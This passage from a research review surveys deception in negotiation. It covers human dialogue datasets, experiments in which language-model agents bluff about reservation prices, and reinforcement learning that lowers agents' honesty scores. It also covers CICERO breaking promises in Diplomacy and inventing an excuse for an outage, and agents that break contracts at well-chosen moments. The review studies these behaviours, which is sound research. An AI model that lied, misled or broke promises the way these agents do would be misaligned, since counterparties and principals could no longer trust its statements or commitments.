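"Rarely" doesn't give a rate, though, and counting the lies would require deciding what the players' questions mean. In an example from Asher and colleagues, one player asks, "anyone got some ore?" and another, holding two ore, answers, "nope sorry." The answer is false if the question is about the player's hand, but in Catan the question is also an invitation to trade, and "nope" may just decline it. Asher and colleagues say only that such players "arguably lie or at least misdirect". The earlier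 example, "I can't go below $1.40," raises the same difficulty.

STAC could still provide some of the numbers that Asher and Lascarides had to guess for their safety test. Among players who had the requested resource but kept it, someone could count how many said "no", how many gave an evasive answer and how many admitted to having it. The pilot study doesn't report these counts, and Perret and colleagues simplified their task by assuming that players don't lie.

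### From commitments to trades

In *Grounding Strategic Conversation*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2013) tested whether a listener can use players' commitments to work out what they want. They did this by predicting the trade, if any, at the end of each dialogue. In a four-player game, the player whose turn it is can swap one type of resource for another in 20 ways with each of three partners, so there are 61 possible outcomes, including no trade.

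The method keeps a list of preferences for each player, in which one preference can depend on another. In one dialogue, a player called Rainbow asks for clay, and three others refuse. Rainbow then asks for ore. The method adds a preference for ore to Rainbow's list and marks the earlier preference for clay to be ignored if Rainbow gets ore. Another player, Kittles, has ore and asks for wheat in return, and Rainbow agrees. Both players' lists now include trading Rainbow's wheat for Kittles's ore, so the method correctly predicts that trade.

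The test dialogues contained 92 trades, and another 164 dialogues ended without one, so always predicting "no trade" would have been right 64% of the time. Working from the annotators' labels, the method was right 92% of the time and got the partners and resources exactly right in 75 of the 92 trades. A simpler method, which carried details over from one offer to the next and predicted a trade only when somebody accepted, was right 87.5% of the time. It missed some trades that nobody had accepted in words, including one in which a player wrote, "got a wheat for a clay," and the other just made the swap.

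When the method used the raw text instead of hand-made labels, its accuracy fell to 73%, and it identified only 34 of the 92 trades. Most of the extra errors came from misreading who was giving what, which is often unclear in messages like "anyone wheat for clay?" Language software has improved greatly since 2013, so the result from hand-made labels is more useful now. It suggests that public commitments are enough to predict most immediate trades, even among players who are hiding things, but it doesn't show that these commitments reveal a player's longer plans.

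Players can also persuade one another without improving their offers. Lascarides and Guhe reported in 2019 that people playing Catan were more likely to accept a trade that departed from their declared strategy if the offer came with a description of what it could lead to. Someone might say, "With this clay you could build a road next turn." Such a statement can be true and still mislead by leaving out a better option. Catan is too complicated for players to think through every possibility, so mentioning one can make it seem more important than it is. This would probably work less well on a buyer comparing two simple prices.

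### Hats, a television and firewood

The next three collections come from paid online workers, most of whom negotiated with a stranger and had no further dealings with them. In the first, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built for their paper *Deal or No Deal?*, two people divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person has private point values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each.

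Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Ben values the book at 4, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. If Ann takes the hats and Ben takes the rest, she gets 6 points and he gets 10. If Ben says, "I'd really like a hat," he can later pretend that giving up the hats is a sacrifice. The file contains both sets of values, so a researcher can see that the hats are worthless to him, although no annotator has marked the sentence as a bluff. Software agents trained on these dialogues also learned to feign interest in this way. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a top score.

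CraigslistBargain, from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), is closer to the sack of rice. The workers haggle in free text over items from real advertisements, such as furniture, phones and cars. In one dialogue, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275, and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer complains about its age and suggests $150. The seller comes down to $245 and offers free delivery because the buyer lives nearby, and they settle on $225 with delivery. A simple program labels the messages as questions, proposals, counterproposals and so on, which is enough to study how offers change. The promise of delivery means little, though, because the seller had no television to deliver.

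In CaSiNo, by Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), two people preparing for a camping trip divide packages of food, water and firewood. Annotators labelled the tactics in 396 of the dialogues. They used "elicit preference" when one camper asks what the other needs most, "self-need" when a camper mentions a need of their own, and "other-need" when a camper mentions someone else's, such as children who drink a lot of water. Another label covers remarks that play down the partner's needs. Researchers can compare a stated need with the speaker's real priorities, but they can't check whether the story about the children is true.

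Hale and colleagues added a larger collection, KODIS, in 2025. It contains thousands of disputes between a customer and a seller, with participants from more than 75 countries. The scenario is meant to make people angry, which is rare in the earlier collections.

### Lies marked by the liars

The fifth collection partly solves the problem of counting lies by asking the players. In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves in secret, and no agreement is binding. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov and colleagues, 2020) recorded 12 games between players recruited from the game's enthusiasts. Senders marked each message as true or a lie, and receivers marked whether they believed it.

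*PU-Lie* (2025), a study of automatic lie detection, puts the share of deceptive messages at about 4.5%. It includes a message marked as true, in which Turkey tells an ally, "I'll move to defend against Italy while you move west," and one marked as a lie, in which Italy asks, "We're friends, right?" and then claims that every message it has sent in the game has been true.

That comes to about 65 lies per game, or nine per player, and one well-timed lie is enough to ruin an ally. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. More than half the lies must therefore have been about something else, such as friendship or past honesty.

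Receivers missed most of the lies. Peskov and colleagues also trained a program on the messages, the preceding conversation and the balance of power between the two players, and it detected lies nearly as well as the receivers did. An earlier study of Diplomacy, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae and colleagues, 2015), found that sudden shifts in the balance of politeness, positive feeling or talk about future plans between two allies tended to come before a betrayal. These shifts are signs that a relationship is changing, but they don't identify which sentence is false.

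Because lies are rare, even a good detector's warnings are hard to act on. Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of true messages. Out of 1,000 messages, 45 are lies and 955 are true. The detector flags 36 of the lies and about 48 of the true messages, so most of its warnings are false alarms. A player who broke with an ally at every warning would soon have no allies. Accuracy by itself is a poor measure of a detector, because one that never flagged anything would be right 95.5% of the time.

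People can deceive much more often when they are told to. In *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (2022), Sicilia, Healy and colleagues paid people to mislead a program that was trying to identify an object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions, and collected 3,746 such dialogues. The program found the object in 19% of them, compared with 52% for similar programs with cooperative partners.

### Missing labels and small stakes

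The Diplomacy labels cover only lies in the narrow sense. Peskov and colleagues told players that a liar typically says something they know is false in order to deceive the listener. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, points out that some top players deceive without ever saying anything untrue. Such a player can honestly mark every message as true, so the 4.5% does not include misdirection.

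It also leaves out some broken promises. A player may sincerely promise support and then change their mind before submitting moves, so the ally loses a territory even though the promise was not a lie. If the player then claims to have mistyped the move, that excuse is a lie, but it is about a commitment already broken. In principle, a researcher could find broken promises by comparing messages with moves, but somebody first has to turn the prose into definite commitments. *Should I Trust You?* had expert annotations of this kind for only 344 messages. STAC is less useful for studying broken promises because players normally carry out a swap as soon as they agree on it.

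These collections also don't mark which implicatures are safe. In *Modelling Strategic Conversation*, an early description of the STAC project, Afantenos, Asher and colleagues (2012) ask whether a speaker could plausibly deny having answered a question. The STAC labels show that a reply is an answer, but not whether the speaker could plausibly deny having given one.

The stakes limit how far these numbers apply to commerce. Someone haggling for a few cents has little reason to prepare a convincing lie but also little to fear from getting caught, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Catan and Diplomacy give players more reason to care, and STAC's players competed in leagues, but in both games, when one player wins, everyone else loses. A shop and its supplier usually both want the relationship to last, so the 4.5% from Diplomacy is a poor estimate of how often a rice seller lies.

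Another problem with testing language models on these collections is that a model may have seen the dialogues in training, perhaps with the labels attached, and could then recall an answer instead of working it out. The files have been online for years, and researchers still use them. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026), for example, draws on STAC. With STAC, one could check for recall by changing the players' hands. If the player who says "nope sorry" now has no ore, the reply is honest, and a model that still labels it a lie is probably not using the hand.

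## Do language model agents bluff, and does it pay?

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by staging their own negotiations. They invent the scenarios, give each agent a private price, and compare what the agent writes with what they told it. They can also rerun the same negotiation many times and change only what the agents know.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with rice and nine other groceries, all worth $5 or less. They ran every product under four conditions:

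- Both agents know both reservation prices.
- Only the seller knows both. The buyer knows its own price and the range the seller's came from.
- Only the buyer knows both, and the seller has a range.
- Each agent knows its own price and a range for the other's.

Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself eight times per product in each condition, for 320 trials per model. A profitable deal was always possible, and the agents reached one in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition.

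GPT-5.2 judged each trial with hidden information, using the full conversation and both real prices. It scored honesty on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier, and credulity from 0 for an agent that questions or ignores everything to 4 for one that trusts the other side even against its own interest. The table covers the two conditions in which one side knew more.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Uninformed seller's share of surplus |
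| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 58% | 64% |

The better-informed agents regularly misled the others but still got less than half of the surplus. The uninformed agents weren't especially suspicious. Their credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

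### What a low honesty score means

A score of 1 means making misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet about one's limit. An average of 1.1 could therefore come from consistently misleading claims or from a mixture of lies and silence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare and that most scores were 1 or 2.

The top half of the scale is an odd standard for a negotiator. To score 3, a seller has to be quite open about its floor, and to score 4, it has to help the buyer at its own expense, which its principal presumably wouldn't want. A seller that says nothing false but keeps its floor private scores 2, and the informed agents score between 0.7 and 1 point below that.

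Some individual scores are also debatable. In one rice trial, a Qwen seller told the buyer that the market rate was $2.65 a bag, and later called a bid of $2.30 "a bit tight" for its quality standards. The judge gave the seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about its floor. The seller could get only $2.08 on the open market, but the buyer would have had to pay $2.58 there, which is not far from $2.65. The seller also never named a floor, so a human judge might well have given it a 1.

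In the bread trial mentioned earlier, the Claude Opus 4.7 seller had a reservation price of $1.32 and said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". Miceli-Barone and colleagues count this as misrepresenting its cost. But the seller's instructions gave $1.32 as the price it could get on the market and didn't mention what the loaf cost to bake, so the claim about flour was unsupported. Its later claim, "I can't go below $2.30", was plainly false given its reservation price.

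The judge is also one of the five models under test. It scored both Claude models a little lower than itself when one side knew more, and it may be more lenient towards a style like its own. The gaps between models are mostly 0.2 or less, so the ranking is not very reliable. The finding that all five score well below 2 is more reliable, because a modest bias in the judge wouldn't reverse it.

### Why knowing less helped

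In theory, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.60 can demand $2.59, refuse to move, and keep nearly all the gain from the trade. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain the opposite result by *anchoring*, the tendency of a first offer to pull the final price towards it. The uninformed agent opens with an extreme price, and the informed agent concedes towards it.

A made-up rule shows how this could work. Each agent opens with the best price for itself that the other might accept, and then both concede at the same pace until they meet halfway between their opening offers. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will take no less than $1.50 and the buyer will pay no more than $2.60. An agent that knows the other's limit opens there, so an informed buyer offers $1.50 and an informed seller asks $2.60. An agent that knows only the range in which the other's limit could fall opens at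 the far end of that range, which is $1.20 for a buyer and $3.00 for a seller.

| Who knows both prices | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | They meet at | Buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $1.50 | $2.60 | $2.05 | 50% |
| Seller only | $1.20 | $2.60 | $1.90 | 64% |
| Buyer only | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.25 | 32% |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 45% |

In the actual trials, buyers got 50–56% when both sides knew everything, 58–70% when only the seller did, 32–37% when only the buyer did, and 40–53% when neither did. The rule is only a rough approximation, because with other reservation prices it would give wider gaps than the agents produced. But it shows how an agent can do worse with more knowledge if it uses that knowledge to make a reasonable opening offer.

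The bread trial fits this account. Neither agent knew the other's limit. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20, noting privately that it was starting near the top of the buyer's range to anchor the negotiation. They settled on $2.30, close to the $2.35 midpoint of their openings and well above the $1.98 midpoint of their real limits, which gave the seller about three-quarters of the surplus. The seller also lied that its floor was $2.30, but this can't have helped, because both agents submit their offers at the same time and the buyer had already bid $2.30 when the message reached it.

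Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test anchoring separately, which they could have done by fixing the opening offers and varying only what the agents know. In one passage, they write that the uninformed side makes the concessions that move the price, which contradicts their results.

The conflict with theory is also smaller than it looks. Theory predicts that the better-informed side does better partly because it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which neither side can do when both name prices at the same time. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, take turns instead. In the shortest version, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it.

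When the seller made the only offer, all ten models gained more as sellers if they knew the buyer's exact limit than if both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the only offer, knowing the limit left the seller's gains unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. The models therefore profited from information when they could make the final offer, largely in line with theory. In longer exchanges the pattern varied by model, and an informed agent that moved second could end up with less than its uninformed opponent.

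None of this shows that bluffing loses money. Each of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models played only against itself, so whatever its buyer lost, its seller gained. If a model closes every deal, its average share over both roles has to be exactly half, however much it lies. All five models averaged about half, with honesty scores from 1.11 to about 1.36, but these results can't show whether honesty reduces an agent's share. Testing that would require playing an agent that is allowed to bluff and one that isn't against the same opponents.

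### Start high, then give way

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, mostly at Yale, paired five models in every combination of buyer and seller over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Neither side knew the other's limit. In a third of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

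The agents used one command to send messages and another to make offers. This meant nobody had to decide whether a message such as "I can probably do $52" was an offer, and a program could calculate each side's gain.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. It took 47% of the surplus as a buyer and 77% as a seller, averaged over its completed deals with all five opponents. It also closed the most deals, 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller. It combined an extreme opening with large concessions, which may be why its hard bargaining didn't lose it more sales. As a seller it opened at 3.04 times its floor on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller.

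At these averages, a seller with a floor of $100 would open at $304. Conceding 55% of the gap between its price and its floor would bring the price down to about $192, and doing so again would bring it to about $141. Both concessions look generous to the buyer, but the first only brings the price slightly below where the other models started.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer. It conceded fastest and took the smallest share of the surplus (24%), yet it also closed the smallest share of possible deals (86%).

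When no profitable deal existed, o3 as a buyer pressured some sellers into losses. GPT-4.1 sold below its own floor in 11.5% of those negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did when playing against itself. Bergemann and colleagues didn't score honesty, so it is unclear how much of this pressure came from false claims and how much from low bids and persistence.

The instructions given to every model also recommended anchoring, precise figures and pressure tactics. The tournament therefore partly measured how well each model followed bargaining advice, and o3 may not open at three times its floor without that advice.

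### Who wins, and who only loses less

In the supply-chain study by Liang and Xu, a buyer and a seller negotiate an order size and a total payment, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and retails for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, so it may be tempted to claim that demand is low.

The nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium benchmark. If each round of delay shrinks the gains by the discount factors in the agents' instructions, the models captured only 66% of the surplus.

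Strong and weak models differed most clearly in how often they accepted bad deals. The weakest model from each provider, such as GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the top models never did. Some of the profit that a tough negotiator earns from a weak model therefore probably comes from the weak model's poor arithmetic.

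A stronger model doesn't reliably get a bigger share. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9%, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Qwen3-Max, the top Qwen model, got only 27% when it sold to top models from other providers. When models played themselves, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen's. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller penalty in retail haggling, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more.

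Liang and Xu also ran the negotiations with numbers only. When two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated without messages, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so talking had shifted about a tenth of the surplus to the seller. For the two stronger Gemini models, removing messages shifted surplus towards sellers instead. This is fairly direct evidence that messages change the price. It doesn't show whether the messages that worked were true, because Liang and Xu scored the contracts and not the agents' honesty.

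The two studies agree that an agent needs to know its own limit and not rush, and that winning depends on more than a model's general ability. Liang and Xu find that the provider matters more, perhaps because companies train their models to behave differently, while Bergemann and colleagues point to opening offers and concessions. These explanations are compatible, since a provider's training could make a model open low or concede quickly. Neither study relies on lying to explain why some agents win.

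### Two bluffs that misfire

Erdogan and colleagues reproduce a negotiation in which the buyer believed the seller's lie, but the lie still failed. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. In its private notes, the seller calculated that this would earn it 2.6 but decided to push for more. It told the buyer, "25 is below my cost," and asked for 34.

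The buyer concluded in its notes that the seller's cost was probably a little above 25, and it raised its bid to 26, which it called its best offer. The seller had the last move. Accepting would have earned it 3.6, but it repeated that the price was below its cost and rejected the deal, so both sides got nothing.

The bluff had worked until the last move, drawing out a higher bid of 26. It failed because the seller acted as if its own claim were true and turned down the 26, which a calculating bluffer would have taken. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish deceptive intent or prove that the lie caused the higher bid.

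*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) gives a broader view of when bluffing works, using an adapted card game in which four players collect sets of animals. One player can challenge another for an animal they both hold by laying money cards face down. Some of these cards are worth zero. The other player either accepts the hidden money and hands over the animal, or makes a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher amount wins. An offer of only zeros is a bluff, and a counteroffer of ten coins is enough to beat it.

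Seven cheaper language models and three simple hand-written programs played 242 games. The table covers 98 of those games and lists the players in order of skill rating.

| Player | Share of offers that were bluffs |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 17.0% |
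| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.2% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.7% |

Among the language models, the two best players bluffed least and the worst player bluffed most. But two of the programs bluffed about as often as the worst model and still beat most of the field. Success seems to depend on which opponents a player bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed against opponents who had run out of money and made large offers to rich ones. An opponent with no money can only tie an offer of zero, and the challenger wins after three ties, so the bluff is safe.

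Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes made empty offers because it had already wasted its money. In one game it challenged for a goose when it had no money, so any opponent with ten coins could have beaten it. TrackerAgent never accepted a hidden offer, so a bluff against it could work only if TrackerAgent had no money. A model that kept track of which opponents accept hidden offers would learn not to bluff TrackerAgent.

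The players couldn't chat, so these bluffs didn't involve saying anything false, and a model that has learned not to state falsehoods may still make them. The game tests whether a model can judge when a bluff will succeed, but not whether it will lie.

### Training for profit

In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues found that some agents learned to bluff in the book, hat and ball game from *Deal or No Deal?*. They first trained small software agents to imitate human dialogues. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent plays many times and training makes the choices that earned more points more likely. Through this process, some agents learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them, which nobody had programmed them to do. Lewis and colleagues described examples of this bluffing but didn't measure how often it happened or how many points it earned.

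In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The pitches were one-way persuasion, so no negotiating partner could challenge a false claim or ask a follow-up question. The customers were also language models, and real customers might be harder or easier to fool.

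Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain, with its written reasoning switched off. They rewarded it with the share of the surplus it won, or zero if there was no deal, regardless of whether it was honest. They trained the buyer and the seller in separate runs, each against an untrained copy of the model, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The table shows what changed when the trained agent knew both prices and its opponent didn't. Price changes are fractions of the available surplus.

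| Trained role | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in honesty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

On a bag with $1.00 of surplus, the trained buyer would pay about 45 cents less than before. Training thus largely removed the informed side's disadvantage, as agents learned to use what they knew. It also made sellers lose more sales, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO.

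The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers lost money on average by trading. Lying alone couldn't cause this loss, because a buyer has to be willing to exceed its reservation price, whatever it believes about the seller. Liang and Xu's results suggest that stronger models rarely exceed theirs.

In another run, one model learned to play both roles against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favor, and more negotiations failed. In one condition, the total value of the deals fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. Each agent had learned to demand more, so they missed some deals that would have benefited both.

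The trained agents may not have learned to lie in the ordinary sense. In one example, a trained seller with a floor of $4.52 opened a negotiation over salt by saying that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties", and asked for $7.00. They closed in the second round at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty. The untrained model had used nearly the same friendly words with an offer of $5.50, and got a 2. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the harm is in the offers, not the language.

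The judge may therefore be penalizing greedy prices as well as false statements. A second judge could separate the two by scoring the messages with the offers removed. Researchers could also train agents that can exchange only numbers. If those agents gained just as much, the bluffing would be a by-product of hard bargaining and not the source of the profit.

Two further results are reasons to be cautious about the size of the honesty drop. Changing how the CISPO training converted profits into rewards halved the buyer's drop, from 0.36 to 0.18, but preserved most of the price gain. Untrained sellers facing a trained buyer also scored about 0.1 lower for honesty in some conditions. Since these sellers hadn't changed, either the tougher buyer led them to mislead it more, or the judge gave both sides lower scores when the negotiation was hostile.

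Training a model for gains doesn't always make it a tougher negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the lost deals but reduced their share somewhat. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this result to their reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. By contrast, the sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained became greedier and closed fewer deals.

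### Instructions, stakes and newer models

Principals can change an agent's behavior by rewording its instructions, without any training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues never told their agents to deceive, but asked them to plan a bargaining strategy in private. Erdogan and colleagues went further in their trading game, telling each agent that its "sole objective" was its own gain and that statements were unverified. An agent told to get a good price without saying anything false might behave differently, but the results above don't show how that instruction would affect the price it gets.

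Studies differ on how much instructions matter. In Liang and Xu's study, the patience levels in the prompt mattered far more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on employees' behalf, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These findings may not conflict, because Liang and Xu's patience levels are part of the formula for each side's payoff. Changing them therefore changes the game itself, whereas telling an agent how to behave does not change the payoffs.

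The low value of the groceries may not weaken the evidence much, because a model doesn't keep the goods or spend its own money, and $2 and $2,000 are both just numbers in its instructions. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% from the cheapest items to the most expensive. But models might treat a false statement about a car as more serious than one about bananas, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues haven't yet measured honesty in the scenarios they wrote worth up to $10,000. Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and a seller's false claim could have cost a real person money.

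The models' age matters more. The Yale tournament used o3 and GPT-4.1, which are well behind current models, and *Cattle Trade* used cheap models set to reason only briefly. The ten models Erdogan and colleagues tested are closer to those now in use, though they too ran with little reasoning. These newer models still make odd mistakes. In the 180 bargaining trials in which Claude Sonnet 5 didn't know the other side's limit, it tried to accept a loss-making price 13 times, and in 11 of those it also wrote that the offer should be rejected.

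Newer models can also spot each other's misleading claims. In one trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, the first called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it would have raised the first copy's share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The second, which could see both sides' values, objected and got a fairer deal. A buyer that knew only a range for the other side's values could not have checked the claim.

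## Do language model agents keep their promises?

A promise is easier to check than a claim about a private limit. If a seller says, "I'll deliver on Friday," the buyer will know by the end of Friday whether the seller kept the promise. If the seller says, "I can't go below $2.30," the buyer may never learn whether that was true, because the seller's limit stays private.

To count broken promises, researchers have to find each promise in ordinary prose, work out what it depends on, and compare it with what the speaker later did. Much of this work uses the war game Diplomacy, because the software records every player's secret orders.

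### From a message to a broken promise

In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, England tells Germany that it can take St. Petersburg if it is in Sweden next turn, and adds, "I will support you there." Supporting a move means lending a unit's strength to it. "There" could mean Sweden or St. Petersburg, but annotators who could see the map took the message as a promise that England's fleet in Norway would help a German fleet into Sweden.

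The researchers trained a program to turn messages into promised moves. They count a promise as broken if the move isn't among the player's final orders, and they count agreeing to someone else's proposal as a promise. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the breaks the program flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. The program can't detect a broken alliance if the players never named a move. The rule also ignores conditions, so it would count England as breaking its promise even if Germany never tried to enter Sweden.

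An agent's orders can differ from its words for several reasons. Suppose Germany promises to move its fleet to Sweden, and the fleet doesn't go there.

| Cause | Plan when promising | Plan when ordering | Order submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned break | Attack Norway | Attack Norway | Attack Norway |
| Change of mind | Go to Sweden | Attack Norway | Attack Norway |
| Error | Go to Sweden | Go to Sweden | One that the game rejects |

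Only a record of an agent's plan at the time of a promise can show whether the agent never meant to keep the promise or changed its mind later. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* treats an unannounced change of mind as deception too, because the listener may act on the old promise.

An agent can also plan to break a promise in self-defense. *Richelieu* (2024) describes a game of Diplomacy in which the agent of the same name played Germany and suspected that England's offer of an alliance against France was a trick. It pretended to accept, made peace with France and kept its troops in Belgium. England did attack Belgium, but the attack failed.

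In Diplomacy, comparing a player's promises with their orders reveals a broken promise too late to help anyone who has already relied on it. *Should I Trust You?* therefore uses part of CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy, to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### Was CICERO honest?

Meta built CICERO in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning program. The planner chose moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. If CICERO was playing France and planned to send a fleet to Portugal, its messages were supposed to reflect that. This design ties a promise to the plan CICERO has when it writes the message, but the planner can still choose different moves later.

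Meta's researchers said they had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) quote both descriptions in *AI Deception* and dispute them with examples from CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its support if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

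Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of mind, because CICERO made the promise to England after arranging the attack. The order of the messages strongly suggests that CICERO planned to break the promise. Proving it would require knowing which moves the planner had chosen when CICERO wrote to England, since CICERO could in principle have switched back and forth between plans.

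Park and colleagues' other examples could more easily be changes of mind. In one, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. They also report a lie that didn't involve a promise. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

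Part of the dispute is about what "honest" means. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than truth, regardless of what the designers intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes that Meta engineered CICERO toward honesty but that it was deceptive in effect. It points out that Diplomacy punishes players who reveal hostile plans, and that CICERO filtered its messages to conceal such plans. The North Sea example is hard to reconcile with the claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but a few examples can't refute the claim that it was "largely honest", because that is a claim about frequency.

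*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides some frequencies from 24 later games between CICERO and people.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Detected broken promises | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO and people had almost the same number of detected breaks per player per game, about 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people. CICERO looks more reliable in the rates here because they are per message, not per promise, and it wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human player. The detection program also misses vague pledges of friendship, which are among the promises that Park and colleagues say CICERO broke. People in these games still marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages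 from other people.

### Agents that sign, break and punish

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) had their Diplomacy agents negotiate with contracts instead of words, which avoided the problem of interpreting promises. A contract lists the moves each side may make next turn, so it is clear whether a move complies. Under one procedure, two agents could agree only to leave each other's territory alone, while under another they agreed on exact moves. Agents judged a contract by simulating the next turn under it, and used Nash's bargaining solution to pick deals that were good for both sides.

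When contracts were binding, agents that could sign them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents, called "deviators", break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would comply and chose its best move in response, even if the contract forbade it. It won two to three times as often as agents that always complied.

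The researchers tried two defenses. Some agents refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make the deviator lose. They chose the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning.

Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives the agent 17% and the deviator 15%. An ordinary agent picks the first move. The sanctioning agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives −10 points for the first move and +2 for the second. It picks the second, accepting a chance of winning three points lower in order to punish the deviator. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the agents they had cheated.

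Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until breaking a contract would gain a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. In the version with peace agreements, it kept 99.8% of its contracts. When it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, though it chose moments when it was already in a strong position. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

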